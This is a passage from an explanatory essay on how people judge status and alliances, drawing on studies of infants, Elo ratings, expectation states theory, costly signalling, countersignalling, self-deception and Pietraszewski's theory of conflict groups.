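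Attention is also an imperfect guide to whether someone's rank comes from dominance or prestige. In 2013, Joey Cheng and colleagues had small groups of students who didn't know one another rank the equipment they would need after a crash on the moon. Members whom the others rated as dominant or prestigious had more influence on the group's answer. Other participants watched recordings while wearing eye trackers, and they looked more at both kinds of member.

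Skills that earn prestige in one society may earn none in another, but people in different societies seem to judge status by a common principle. Patrick Durkee, Aaron Lukaszewski and David Buss (2020) used ratings from 14 countries of how 240 characteristics would affect a person's standing among their peers. The effect depended mostly on whether a characteristic made someone seem able and willing to benefit others, and much less on whether it made them seem able and willing to harm others. This counts somewhat against the idea that dominance is an equally good way to gain status, although people may give way to a bully without agreeing that the bully has high standing. Zachary Garfield, Kristen Syme and Edward Hagen (2020) found that ethnographers' descriptions of leaders in about 60 mostly non-industrial societies frequently mentioned knowledge and intelligence.

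### What infants expect

Body size is one of the simplest cues to dominance, and children seem to use it before they can talk. Thomsen and colleagues (2011), in *Big and Mighty*, showed infants animations of a large block and a small one, each with an eye and a mouth. The blocks first crossed a platform separately, in opposite directions. Then both set off at once and bumped into each other in the middle until one bowed and moved aside to let the other pass. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. The 16 infants in the first experiment, aged 11 to 16 months, looked for an average of 20 seconds when the large block gave way and 12 seconds when the small one did.

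The infants in the first experiment were probably responding to the conflict, rather than simply finding a large block toppling over more interesting to watch. To test this, the researchers showed other infants the same movement by a block on its own, and by a block standing behind the other's back. They also showed blocks without faces passing in front of each other. The size of the block made no significant difference in any of these cases.

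In a second experiment, 10-month-olds looked for about 22 seconds when the large block yielded and 14 when the small one did, but 8-month-olds showed no such difference. The age difference doesn't show whether the expectation matures or babies learn it, since by ten months they have had many chances to see larger people get their way.

Infants also take allies into account. *Friends matter*, from the University of British Columbia, reports that babies expect characters from larger groups to get their way. *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships* adds that this depends on the allies being able to see the conflict. When two groups had three members each but only one group could see the conflict, infants aged 9 to 12 months expected that group's member to win. When one group was larger but a barrier hid the conflict from both sides' allies, the infants had no expectation about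 who would win.

Infants may find it harder to predict that a past winner will win again when size gives no clue. In *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance*, 18-month-olds looked longer when an agent that had lost before won a new kind of conflict, but 15-month-olds did not. An earlier study by Olivier Mascaro and Gergely Csibra found this expectation at 15 months, so the age at which it appears is uncertain.

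### From contests to a ranking

People can learn a hierarchy from contests without watching every possible pair. If they know that A outranks B and B outranks C, they can infer that A outranks C, which is called *transitive inference*. This is faster than watching every pair, since a group of nine has 36 pairs, and it also covers pairs that may never clash.

Real contests are less tidy, since the better player sometimes loses. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, turns results into probabilities. If A's rating is *R*ₐ and B's is *R*ᵦ, the predicted chance that A wins is

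*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

After each game, the winner gains *K* × (1 − *P*) points, where *P* is the winner's predicted chance of winning, and the loser loses the same number. A surprising win therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one. The step size *K* limits how much one game can change a rating.

Suppose A, B and C all start at 1000 and *K* is 100. A beats B, and then B beats C.

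| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| After A beats B | 1050 | 950 | 1000 |
| After B beats C | 1050 | 1007 | 943 |

The first game is even, so A gains 50 points. B then has a 43% chance of winning the second game and gains 57 points for winning it. A is now 107 points ahead of C, which gives A about a 65% chance of beating C, although they have never met. Two results are not much evidence, and a 65% chance reflects that better than simply concluding that A outranks C.

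An attentive observer would see B's win over C as indirect good news about A, who beat B, but Elo leaves A's rating at 1050 because it changes only the ratings of the two who have just played. The order of the games also affects Elo's predictions. After the sequence in the table, Elo gives A a 56% chance of winning a rematch with B, but the chance would be 59% if B had beaten C first and then lost to A.

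Kumaran and colleagues tested whether people learn hierarchies in this way. Their 28 participants learned who had more power in two fictitious companies, each with nine people in a fixed order. One company included the participant and the other a close friend. In each training trial, participants saw two neighbours in the order, guessed which had more power, and then learned the answer. In test trials, they saw people who were not neighbours, such as the fourth and the sixth, and got no feedback.

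Counting wins can't rank the nine people in this task, because everyone except the top and bottom person wins against one neighbour and loses to the other, so seven would be tied. The researchers compared an Elo-style model with a Bayesian one, which represents many possible sets of power levels for all nine people at once. In the Bayesian model, a result between two people can change the estimates for the other seven, and the spread of the possibilities measures how uncertain the learner is. The model also includes slight forgetting, because participants needed about 200 trials to become proficient even though the feedback was always correct.

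The Bayesian model was the better fit for 22 of the 28 participants when they made choices about their own company, and for 23 when they made choices about their friend's. Nearly all of its advantage came from the first half of the experiment, when people were still learning the order. The researchers caution that other approximately Bayesian methods could produce the same behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that people update a picture of the whole group, but offices rarely have a single fixed ranking, and people in them rarely get feedback on their guesses.

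### Families and popularity

Baboons also know the ranks of other members of their group. Dominant females often grunt as they approach lower-ranking mothers, who sometimes reply with fear barks. *Bioacoustic Field Research* describes an experiment in which Dorothy Cheney and colleagues played recordings that reversed the roles, so that a high-ranking female seemed afraid of a lower-ranking one. Listeners reacted more strongly to these recordings than to a version that added grunts from a third female who outranked both, and whose presence explained the fear.

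Female baboons belong to families that rank above or below one another. Bergman, Beehner and colleagues (2003), in *Hierarchical classification by rank and kinship in baboons*, used recordings to simulate quarrels in which the lower-ranking female won. Baboons responded more strongly when the two females came from different families than from the same one. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who's Who on the Savannah* explains the difference. If two sisters swap ranks, only relationships within their family change, but if females from different families swap, the ranks of both families change too.

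The baboons seem to combine each female's rank with her family, which takes more than remembering a list of winners. But they may not understand what would follow from a reversal between families. Such reversals might be rarer than those within a family, and a baboon could react to one just because it is rare.

People register rank even when they have no immediate use for it. After the learning task, Kumaran and colleagues asked participants only which company each person belonged to. Activity in the left amygdala and the front of the hippocampus, two areas deep in the brain, still varied with the person's rank. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* reports that these areas respond specifically when people learn social hierarchies, while the back of the hippocampus and part of the frontal lobe also respond to non-social ones. The brain seems to use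 both general processes and more specifically social ones. As with the brain area for reading, this doesn't show that natural selection made the social ones.

Similar results come from groups whose members know one another. Zerubavel, Bearman and colleagues (2015), in *Neural mechanisms tracking popularity in real-world social networks*, studied two groups, each with 13 members according to *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *The Social Circuits that Track How We Like People and Ideas* (2014) describes the method. Members of student organisations rated how much they liked one another, and the researchers calculated each person's popularity from the ratings. Some weeks later, the students lay in a scanner and saw faces for about a second each. They only had to decide whether each face belonged to someone in their organisation.

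Brain activity increased with the person's popularity, both in areas involved in reward and in areas involved in thinking about other minds. This remained true after the researchers controlled for things like attractiveness. The link between popularity and activity in the reward areas was strongest in students who were popular themselves.

People can like a colleague without following their advice, so popularity isn't quite the same as status. *Neural Representations of Popularity and Leadership Status Relate to Conformity* separates the two in a larger sample of 92 students from nine groups, and finds that brain activity carried information about both. Students whose reward areas responded more strongly to peers who outranked them were more likely to match their group's drinking habits. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that noticing rank made them conform.

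### Guessing before any contest

At the start of the meeting, the newcomer has to guess who ranks above whom without having seen anyone win or lose. *Expectation states theory*, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues began to develop in the 1950s, explains how people make such guesses and why they often come true. Berger started from Robert Bales's observation that discussion groups of apparent equals soon became unequal, with a few members doing much of the talking.

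According to the theory, people working on a shared task form expectations, often unconsciously, about how useful each person's contributions will be. When the group expects more of someone, it gives them more chances to speak, judges their suggestions more kindly and changes its mind for them more often. If members differ in a visible attribute that their society values unequally, such as job or gender, that attribute sets the expectations, even if it has nothing to do with the task. Berger and colleagues assumed that the attribute counts unless something shows that it shouldn't, and called this assumption the *burden of proof*. For example, a committee choosing the food for a party may listen to a surgeon more than to a cleaner.

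James Moore tested this in 1968 with students at a junior college. They judged which of two colours covered more of a pattern, using patterns too ambiguous for any answer to be obviously right. Each student believed that her unseen partner came from either Stanford or a high school. When the partner appeared to disagree, students changed their answers more often if they thought the partner was from Stanford. In a study of mock juries in the 1950s, Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues found that jurors with higher-status jobs talked more, had more influence and were more likely to become foreman.

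People often have several attributes that point in different directions. The theory assumes that they combine all of them, with each additional attribute on the same side adding less. If a doctorate has a strength of 0.3 and seniority 0.2, together they count for

1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.2) = 0.44

rather than 0.5. People combine any attributes that count against the person in the same way and subtract the result. If our doctor also has an attribute that counts against her with a strength of 0.2, her overall expectation is 0.24. (These strengths are made up for illustration.)

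The newcomer can use the theory without sharing the group's prejudices, because predicting that the committee will follow the surgeon only requires knowing what the committee expects of surgeons. The prediction can also come to appear correct because it is shared, since someone who gets more chances to speak has more chances to seem competent. Whether such judgements are accurate therefore depends partly on whether they are meant to predict influence or ability. The theory covers groups that want to succeed at a common task, and is less useful for understanding rivals who are trying to frighten each other.

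### Is the desire for status innate?

People also judge their own rank, and Robin Hanson suspects they do it badly. In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, he proposes that humans evolved to infer their status in the wider community from their absolute wealth, which would have worked while average wealth hardly changed. If he is right, rising wealth since the industrial revolution has led nearly everyone in rich countries to conclude that they rank highly. Hanson uses this to explain trends from longer schooling to falling fertility. The idea is speculative, and most of those trends have other explanations. It would be more convincing if people who grew richer along with all their neighbours came to believe they had risen above them.

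Most people seem to care about their rank, whatever they believe it to be. Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Laura Howland (2015) reviewed the research and concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. They found that people's self-esteem and health appear to depend on the respect they get, and that people react strongly when that respect is threatened. But a desire can be deep and universal without being innate, because every child might learn that good things happen to people whom others admire.

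Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human social drives, calls this possibility "convergent learning" and rejects it. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he argues that people find it rewarding in itself to believe someone likes or admires them. The reward is larger when that person seems important, so approval from someone who controls the budget feels better than approval from a stranger. He points out that children seek admiration early, that some people care about it much more than others who grew up in similar surroundings, and that people generally can't stop caring even when nothing else depends on it.

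Byrnes also argues that compliments must be rewarding in themselves. On his account of how the brain learns, people do something either because a reward has regularly followed within about a second, or because they are consciously aiming at something else. Someone who enjoys a compliment isn't usually thinking about its long-term benefits.

Alternatively, people may learn to seek status because it brings influence. A young child can do very little without other people's help, and a child whom others admire gets more of it. To learn to seek admiration, the child needs only a general tendency to repeat whatever gives them control over events. This can explain why the desire for status appears early, since babies depend on adults' attention from birth. If admiration benefits some children more than others, learning could also explain some of the differences between people. The argument from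 timing depends on a theory of learning that supporters of this view need not accept, because something that reliably leads to rewards may come to feel rewarding itself.

This explains less well why the desire for status persists. If people valued status only for the influence it brought, they should gradually lose interest wherever it brought none, such as on a forum where nobody knows their real name. Byrnes would expect them to keep caring. But a decades-old habit may take a long time to fade, so a fair test would have to follow people for years.

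Byrnes has since revised his account, and in June 2026 he added a note to the essay saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading. He is more confident than before that the wish for admiration has an innate basis, but he now thinks the same innate drive, which he calls "Approval Reward", also directly produces other behaviour, such as avoiding blame and following norms. He had already suggested that status-seeking as a whole probably involves at least two innate drives as well as learned strategies. Both sides can therefore agree that children have to learn what impresses the people around them, such as football or piety, while disagreeing about whether the enjoyment of impressing people is also learned.

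## What do status signals reveal, and why are motives hidden?

The colleague who mentions a doctorate in the supplier meeting presumably wants the others to think well of them, but so would someone without a doctorate. The newcomer therefore has to work out whether the remark is any evidence of skill. Economists and biologists have reached much the same answer, that it depends on how much money, effort or risk the display would require of someone who lacks the skill.

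### When a display carries information

Suppose that being believed skilled is worth 10 units of effort to anyone, and that a display of skill takes 6 units from a skilled person and 14 from an unskilled person. The display might be a difficult qualification that unskilled people could get only after years of extra tuition. A skilled person gains 4 units by making the display, while an unskilled person would lose 4. Only skilled people make it, so an observer can conclude that anyone who does is skilled.

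Now suppose that cheap tutoring reduces the cost to the unskilled to 8. They would gain 2 by sending the display, so they send it as well, and an observer who sees it learns nothing. The skilled still pay 6. With these two types of sender, the display separates them only if

cost to the skilled < value of being believed skilled < cost to the unskilled

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, applied this reasoning to employers, who usually can't tell how productive applicants will be. In his example, some workers produce 1 each and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If that amount is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers get it, because it costs them less than the extra pay and costs the others more.

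Education adds nothing to what these workers produce, and it can leave all of them worse off. If the groups are equally large and employers ignore education, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With a threshold of 1.5 units of education, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, keeping 1.25. If just one of the more productive workers gave up education, that worker would earn only 1, because employers would assume they were less productive.

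### Honesty without waste

Biologists had a similar puzzle about displays such as the peacock's train. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed the *handicap principle*, according to which signals are reliable because they are wasteful, and only a male in good condition can sustain the waste. Grafen (1990) turned this into a mathematical model in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. A male chooses how much to advertise, and females use this to estimate his quality. Advertising reduces his fitness and a higher estimate increases it. Honest signalling can be stable if a little more advertising reduces fitness less for better males, relative to what they gain from a higher estimate.

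In one version of the model, *q* is a male's chance of survival, and advertising at level *a* reduces it to *q* to the power *a*. If a male with a 90% chance raises *a* from 1 to 2, his chance falls by a tenth, to 81%. The same increase halves the chance of a male who starts at 50%, to 25%.

Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, including about honest signals being wasteful. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that Grafen misread his own model. On their reading, its signals are honest because a low-quality male would lose more by bluffing than he would gain, however much or little survival high-quality males give up to signal. They call this a difference in *trade-offs*. Every male gives up some survival for more mates, but weaker males give up more survival for the same gain.

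The worked example supports them. The display would still be informative if it cost the skilled nothing, or if they enjoyed it, as long as it cost the unskilled 14. If it cost everyone 9, its cost to the skilled would be higher than before, but the observer would learn nothing. Benefits can also differ between types. An unskilled person who would lose the job within a week gains less from getting it, so they might not make even a low-cost display.

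Grafen's mathematics implies that a male advertising at his best level would lose by advertising more, but not that his existing advertising is wasted. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, also accepts that Zahavi used the word "handicap" for several different ideas, some of them incompatible with Darwinian logic.

Számadó, Samu and Takács tested the two explanations on 196 students in Budapest in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022). In each round, a computer secretly assigned some players high quality and others low quality. Each of these players sent one of two meaningless symbols to a receiver, who decided whether to give that player a prize of 1,200 forints. The receiver succeeded by giving the prize to high-quality players and refusing it to the others.

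Players sent the symbol that matched their quality 71% of the time when the more expensive symbol cost low-quality players an extra 1,500 forints and high-quality players only 200. This fell to 56% when the extra cost was 1,500 for everyone, and to 49% when the symbols cost the same. It made no significant difference whether high-quality players paid 100 forints for the expensive symbol, paid nothing or received 100. This comparison is slightly unfair to Zahavi, because the cost to honest players varied much less than the penalty for bluffing. Even under the best conditions, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, so people don't necessarily make full use of an informative signal.

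### Why the best qualified may keep quiet

The engineer in the meeting may have a doctorate too but never mention it. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) calls this *countersignalling*, in which people at the top avoid a display that people in the middle use to distinguish themselves from those at the bottom. For example, the newly rich flaunt their money, which families with old money find vulgar, and mediocre students answer easy questions that the best students would be embarrassed to answer.

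They explain it with a job interview. Candidates have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 or 900 to the employer, who pays them what they seem to be worth. Medium and high candidates had good grades and can mention them at no cost. Low candidates would have to lie, and the risk of getting caught costs them at least 300. The employer will also get a reference from a former boss. High candidates expect a good one and low candidates a bad one, while medium candidates are equally likely to get either.

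Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium candidates mention their grades. The candidates can then expect the following pay:

| Candidate | Mentions good grades | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 700, minus at least 300 for lying | 400 |
| Medium | 700 | 650 on average |
| High | 700 | 900 |

Medium-quality candidates mention their grades because the interviewer might otherwise mistake them for low-quality candidates. High-quality candidates don't mention theirs, because they are confident in their references and mentioning grades would make them look medium-quality. Each candidate therefore does best by doing what the interviewer expects.

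The interviewer takes a candidate's silence as a sign of high productivity if the reference is good and of low productivity if it is bad. Someone who overheard the interview without seeing the reference couldn't tell which it meant. If high- and low-productivity candidates are equally common, the eavesdropper's best estimate for a silent candidate is 650, which is wrong by 250 every time. The newcomer to the supplier meeting is in much the same position, while colleagues who have worked with the engineer for years already know what a reference would tell them.

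This outside knowledge can be imperfect. If a quarter of high candidates get bad references and a quarter of low ones get good references, high candidates still expect 712.50 from silence, slightly more than the 700 they would get by mentioning their grades. But the candidates must be unsure what the interviewer will learn. If both sides knew the contents of the reference beforehand, this would be ordinary signalling. Even when conditions suit countersignalling, the model also allows cases in which some of the best-qualified candidates signal and others don't.

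Feltovich and colleagues also tested whether people countersignal, using students at the University of Pittsburgh. Players chose good or bad grades and then received a test score, which depended on their skill in one version of the game and was random in the other. The most skilled players got a small bonus for good grades, so they had to give it up to countersignal. By the last round, slightly more than half of them countersignalled when the test score was informative, and hardly any did when it was random. However, less skilled players also chose good grades less often in the informative version, and in its last round the difference between high-skill and medium-skill players was not statistically significant. A computer played the employers, so the experiment did not test whether people recognise countersignalling.

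### Bending rules without seeming to

If someone admits that they mentioned their doctorate to impress people, they largely spoil the effect, because people disapprove of bragging. Robin Hanson thinks getting around such disapproval is a large part of what human intelligence is for.

In *Homo Hypocritus*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson starts from a puzzle about the social brain hypothesis. If large brains are useful because they help individuals gain dominance through coalitions, our ancestors should have had little use for them. Anthropologists report that nomadic foragers have norms about sharing food, avoiding violence and making decisions together, and that these foragers punish men who boast or give orders, if necessary with exile or death. When a group enforces such norms consistently, its members have little to gain from scheming.

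Hanson's solution is that norms are vague. People can disagree about how much food someone must give away to count as sharing, or how closely related a couple must be to count as incestuous, and a clever person can exploit this. They can scheme where no norm applies, or go up to the limit of one that does. They can influence whether witnesses report an act, argue like a lawyer that it broke no rule, or form a coalition that will interpret it kindly. Most norms come with a norm against deliberately evading them, so Hanson thinks it helps to do all this without realising it.

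Hanson supports the idea that people like having room to manoeuvre by noting that foragers often forbid sex with many more relatives than preventing genetic problems requires, and that they punish sorcery without concrete evidence. But honest people also have a reason to prefer vague rules, because it is easy to obey a precise rule to the letter while defeating its purpose. Catching rule-benders presumably takes much the same skills as bending rules, so large brains could have evolved for either. The post offers no direct test of the hypothesis.

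### Fooling oneself to fool others

Hanson and Kevin Simler developed the claim about self-deception in their book *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). In a podcast interview, *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Hanson explains that many norms depend on motives. If I hit you by accident, you'll probably forgive me, but not if I did it on purpose. People therefore need to have a respectable explanation for their actions ready at all times. Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who explains decisions but doesn't make them.

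Hanson thinks people find it hard to lie about motives they know they have, because the brain doesn't keep its parts separate enough to stop a hidden aim from affecting voice and posture. A salesperson who believes in a bad product doesn't have this problem, because they have no doubts to hide.

He also cites experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Researchers could ask one hemisphere to make the patient stand up, then ask the other why the patient had stood. The patient might say they wanted to get a Coke, rather than admit they didn't know. These experiments are good evidence that people sincerely invent reasons, but not that they do it to look better.

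Much of the book compares the usual explanation of an activity with facts that don't fit it. If students go to college to learn, it is odd that the final year raises their pay about three times as much as other years, although they don't learn more in it. It is also odd that Hanson could attend Stanford classes without registering, and that the professors tended to be flattered when he did. He concludes that students do want to learn, but mainly want to show that they are intelligent, conscientious and willing to conform.

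These facts are better evidence of what employers pay for than of what students want. A student might enrol purely out of interest in history and still earn more later because employers treat the degree as a signal. Spence had similarly pointed out that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling.

Medicine is the book's most surprising example. Hanson says people in regions that consume more medicine are no healthier, and suggests that people provide the extra treatment to show that they care. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objected that people might just overestimate what medicine can do. Hanson replied that people who were just mistaken would choose the wrong treatments, but not consistently choose too many. His reply is convincing for mistakes that people make independently. But if nearly everyone gets the same exaggerated impression of medicine from doctors,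 they will all err in the same direction without any hidden motive.

The biologist Robert Trivers had proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. *Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested part of this idea. Participants took an intelligence test, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Before the persuasion began, all participants reported how confident they were of being among the top two in their group. They named the chance of winning that would make a lottery as attractive to them as a bet on their own result. Overstating their confidence would have lowered their expected winnings, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate.

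The participants who expected to persuade others were privately more confident. An earlier draft, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2016), describes them as 50% more overconfident and less responsive to feedback about their actual performance. The feedback was partly random, which raised some people's confidence by luck, and more confident people were more persuasive face to face. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern, and also that participants who could look for information about their performance searched in ways that gave them more flattering results.

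Outside the laboratory, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) found in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. The title slightly overstates this evidence, because the same trait could have misled both the people being rated and their observers. A fluent speaker, for instance, may seem more able than they are, both to themselves and to others.

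The experiments provide fairly strong evidence that people convince themselves of a claim before trying to persuade others of it. But overrating your performance on a test is very different from being wrong about your motives, such as why you went to university.

### The by-product objection

Van Leeuwen, in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception*, argues that natural selection did not favour self-deception for its usefulness in lying. An early human who wants to keep the food by the river to himself might say there isn't any. If he believes his own lie, he won't get the food, and he ends up worse off than if he had told the truth and shared it. For natural selection to favour self-deception as an aid to lying, it would have to occur almost only when it helped, and the self-deception we see isn't that selective.

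Van Leeuwen gives the example of a quarterback who calms his nerves by convincing himself that his coach won't mind a bad performance. The quarterback may even hope that everyone else expects the coach to be furious, so that they pity him. Self-deceivers also often fool only themselves. In a study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross, students predicted the future of their romantic relationships less accurately than their roommates and parents did, because they were too optimistic.

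The river example is a good objection to self-deception about food, but a weaker objection to Hanson's claim about motives, because a student who wrongly believes they are at university to learn still gets the degree. The optimistic couples are harder for Hanson to explain, though people may persuade others often enough that overconfidence benefits them on average.

Van Leeuwen thinks self-deception is a *spandrel*, a by-product of features of the mind that exist for other reasons. To deceive himself, the quarterback only has to want a belief and be able to concentrate on the evidence for it. The ability to focus on some evidence and ignore the rest is useful for many other purposes. Some apparent hypocrisy may have similarly ordinary causes. For example, a manager who preaches thrift but flies business class may notice other people's spending more than their own.

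The experiments on confidence don't show which of these views is right. Paying people to persuade others gives them a reason to want to feel confident, so a general tendency to believe what one wants would produce the same results as a mechanism that evolved for deception.

### What an observer can rely on

On either view, people's stated reasons are poor evidence of their motives, even when they are sincere. A colleague who supports a supplier "because they're reliable" may believe this and still be siding with a friend. The newcomer can learn more from a case where the two motives would lead to different choices. If the friend switches to another supplier and the colleague soon calls that one reliable too, friendship is the better explanation. Stated reasons do show which reasons the group considers respectable. A language model learns partly from people's explanations of their motives,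 so it might learn their mistakes too.

The meaning of a signal also changes as more people send it. Spence describes a loop in which employers hire people, find out how productive they are and revise what they believe about education. They then offer different pay, which changes how much education the next applicants get. The loop settles only when employers' beliefs lead to results that confirm them.

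The display that cost the skilled 6 and the unskilled 8 would go through the same process. Suppose half the population is skilled, and sending the display is worth 10 times the chance that a sender is skilled. Once everyone sends it, that chance is only 50%. When observers notice this, the display is worth only 5, less than it costs anyone, so people start to give it up. Its use can settle where all the skilled and a quarter of the unskilled send it. Then 80% of senders are skilled and the display is worth 8, which equals its cost to the unskilled, so they gain nothing by sending it more or less often. Observers still learn something from the display, but less than when only the skilled sent it.

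In fashion, people try to stop this process by policing who may send the signal. The forum post *Nuanced and Extreme Countersignaling* gives the example of calling someone a "poser" for wearing a style without belonging to the group cool enough to wear it. The same jacket can then raise one person's standing and lower another's, and an observer can't tell which from the jacket alone.

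## How do people tell who is on whose side?

The supplier vote depends on alliances as well as rank, because a junior colleague with two allies can outvote the budget-holder. Alliances are harder to track than rank. A ranking of 150 people fits in one list, but those people form 11,175 pairs, any of which might be friendly or hostile. They also form 551,300 sets of three, which matter because loyalty can depend on the opponent. Someone may back a friend against a stranger but not against their own sister.

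Even five people can split into two opposed camps in 15 ways. Five of those splits put one person against four, and the other ten put two against three. If some people may stay neutral, there are 90 ways. For 150 people, the number of two-camp splits has 45 digits. Nobody can watch every possible dispute, so people have to infer most alliances from a few observations.

### Shortcuts

The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in the 1940s that people expect relationships to be consistent, so that a friend's friend and an enemy's enemy are both friends. In 1956, Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary showed that if every pair in a group are either friends or enemies, and every set of three is consistent, the group is either united or split into two camps. Five people form ten pairs, which allows 1,024 patterns of friendship and hostility, but only 16 of these are consistent. In a consistent group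 of five, a newcomer who knew how one member got on with each of the other four could work out the remaining six relationships.

The rule gives the newcomer a reasonable first guess about people they have never seen together. Real groups don't always follow it, since two people who both dislike the boss may also dislike each other.

Past support and kinship are also useful clues, apparently even to monkeys. Susan Perry and colleagues (2004) found that capuchins in a fight tend to seek help from individuals who outrank the opponent and who get on better with the asker than with the opponent. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth found that a vervet monkey is more likely to threaten another if their relatives have recently fought each other. The two monkeys may have no quarrel of their own, so the first seems to treat the second as part of a rival family.

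People also use markers they can see or hear. In *Can race be erased?*, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) argue that people rarely display allegiance openly, so it helps to learn which more permanent features go with those displays. These could include dress, dialect, gait or family resemblance. If two colleagues from the old Leeds office defend each other, a newcomer may expect a third person with a Leeds accent to join them. The accent is useful only while it predicts who supports whom, and a new issue may divide people differently.

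### Defining a group by who attacks whom

Psychologists often define a group as people who support one another or think of themselves as "we". In *Toward a computational theory of social groups* (2022), David Pietraszewski objects that such definitions only make sense to someone who already understands groups, so an engineer couldn't use them to build a robot that recognises one. He proposes a more concrete definition for groups in conflict, where conflict means that people harm one another, whether by punching or by gossiping.

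Pietraszewski says a conflict between two people can spread to a third in only four ways. Suppose the five colleagues are Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Erik, and Ana criticises Ben's cost estimate.

| Pattern | What happens next | Who seems to be together |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Ana criticises Carla too | Ben and Carla |
| Alliance | Carla also criticises Ben | Ana and Carla |
| Displacement | Ben criticises Carla | Ana and Carla |
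| Defence | Carla criticises Ana | Ben and Carla |

On this theory, thinking of two people as a group means expecting them to take the matching roles in all four patterns. One pattern isn't enough, since Carla might defend Ben just because she thinks Ana was unfair, and she might not defend him next time.

A newcomer can combine several events to work out who is on whose side. Suppose that after Ana criticises Ben, Carla joins in and Dev objects to Ana's tone. Ben then finds fault with Carla's report, and Ana complains about Erik's timekeeping. Carla's criticism of Ben and Ben's criticism of Carla both link Carla with Ana, while Dev's objection links him with Ben. Ana's complaint about Erik is weaker evidence that he is with Ben. The newcomer's best guess is that Ben, Dev and Erik will outvote Ana and Carla.

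People can also use known alliances to predict behaviour. Someone who knows that Carla is Ana's ally can expect Carla to join in Ana's attacks and Ben to retaliate against either of them. Ana can make the same prediction, so she should be more willing to criticise Ben when Carla is in the room and less willing when Dev is.

Pietraszewski extends the theory to large groups by letting many people fill one role. An observer then doesn't have to consider millions of soldiers individually to understand that Britain and the United States fought on the same side in the Second World War. The extension also explains why people retaliate against someone who took no part in an attack but belongs to the attacker's group. Because the roles depend on who is fighting whom, two sides in a civil war can become one group when a foreign army invades.

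### What the theory leaves out

In a commentary published with the paper, Denis Tatone points out that the same events can have other explanations. Ana may have criticised both Ben and Erik because she is harsh with everyone. Ben may have criticised Carla because she ranks below him, just as an animal that loses a fight often attacks a weaker one. His criticism would then be evidence of a hierarchy, but it wouldn't show that Ana and Carla are on the same side. Seeing all four patterns would help rule out these explanations, but the newcomer may have to predict the vote after seeing only one or two.

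Other commentators object that groups do more than fight. Lotte Thomsen argues that people use the same idea of a group when they share childcare or look after the sick, and that an observer needs some idea of a unit before treating its members as interchangeable. Levine and Philpot, in *Conciliation and meta-contrast for conflict group membership*, add that consolation and care are as important in a conflict as attack. Pietraszewski replies that he meant only to explain how people represent groups in conflict, and that a complete theory will need other kinds of event. This reply is fair for coalitions, which are defined by taking sides. But the theory leaves out a good deal of evidence about who will side with whom, such as who comforts whom after a conflict.

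Janet Wiles and colleagues argue that what looks like conflict to an outsider may be cooperation to the people involved. Two engineers who harshly criticize each other's designs could be close allies in an office where that is normal. Jordan Suchow notes that people can also disagree about who belongs to a group. An online forum may secretly hide someone's posts from everyone else, so that the person still believes they are a member. To follow such cases, an observer has to track what each person believes about the group, which requires theory of mind.

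Pietraszewski accepts these points as further problems to solve. He also concedes that his theory assumes an ability to recognise what counts as harm. That may be the hardest part in a meeting, where a polite question can be an attack. The paper reports no new experiments, so the four patterns are best seen as a precise hypothesis about what people expect.

### Who said what?

There is more experimental evidence on whether people track alliances without meaning to. By 2001, many psychologists believed that people automatically notice the race, sex and age of everyone they meet. Kurzban and colleagues doubted that this was true of race, because our ancestors travelled mostly on foot and would rarely have met anyone from a population different enough to count as another race. Natural selection could therefore hardly have favoured a mechanism for noticing it. The researchers proposed that people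 notice race because, in many societies, it helps predict who is allied with whom.

One experiment tested this using memory errors. Students saw photographs of eight young men from two rival basketball teams that had been in a fight. Each photograph appeared for 8.5 seconds with something the man had said, such as "you were the ones that started the fight". After 24 statements and a one-minute distraction, the students had to remember who had said what. They made many mistakes, which helped show whether they had mentally sorted the speakers by team, because someone who has done so will confuse two teammates more often than two opponents.

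Each team had two black and two white players, so race did not indicate which team a player was on. In one version, all the players wore the same colour and only what they said showed which team they were on. In a second version, one team wore grey and the other wore yellow. The researchers then repeated the race experiments with new photographs and ran a version in which the teams mixed men and women instead.

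The table shows how strongly students grouped the speakers, on a scale where 0 means no tendency to confuse people within a category and 1 is the maximum.

| Grouping by | Same shirts | Team shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Team (first race experiments) | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Race (first photographs) | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Race (new photographs) | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Sex | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The students watched the argument for less than four minutes. With the first photographs and team shirts, the average student made about three times as many errors within teams as between them. The remaining grouping by race was not statistically significant with the new photographs.

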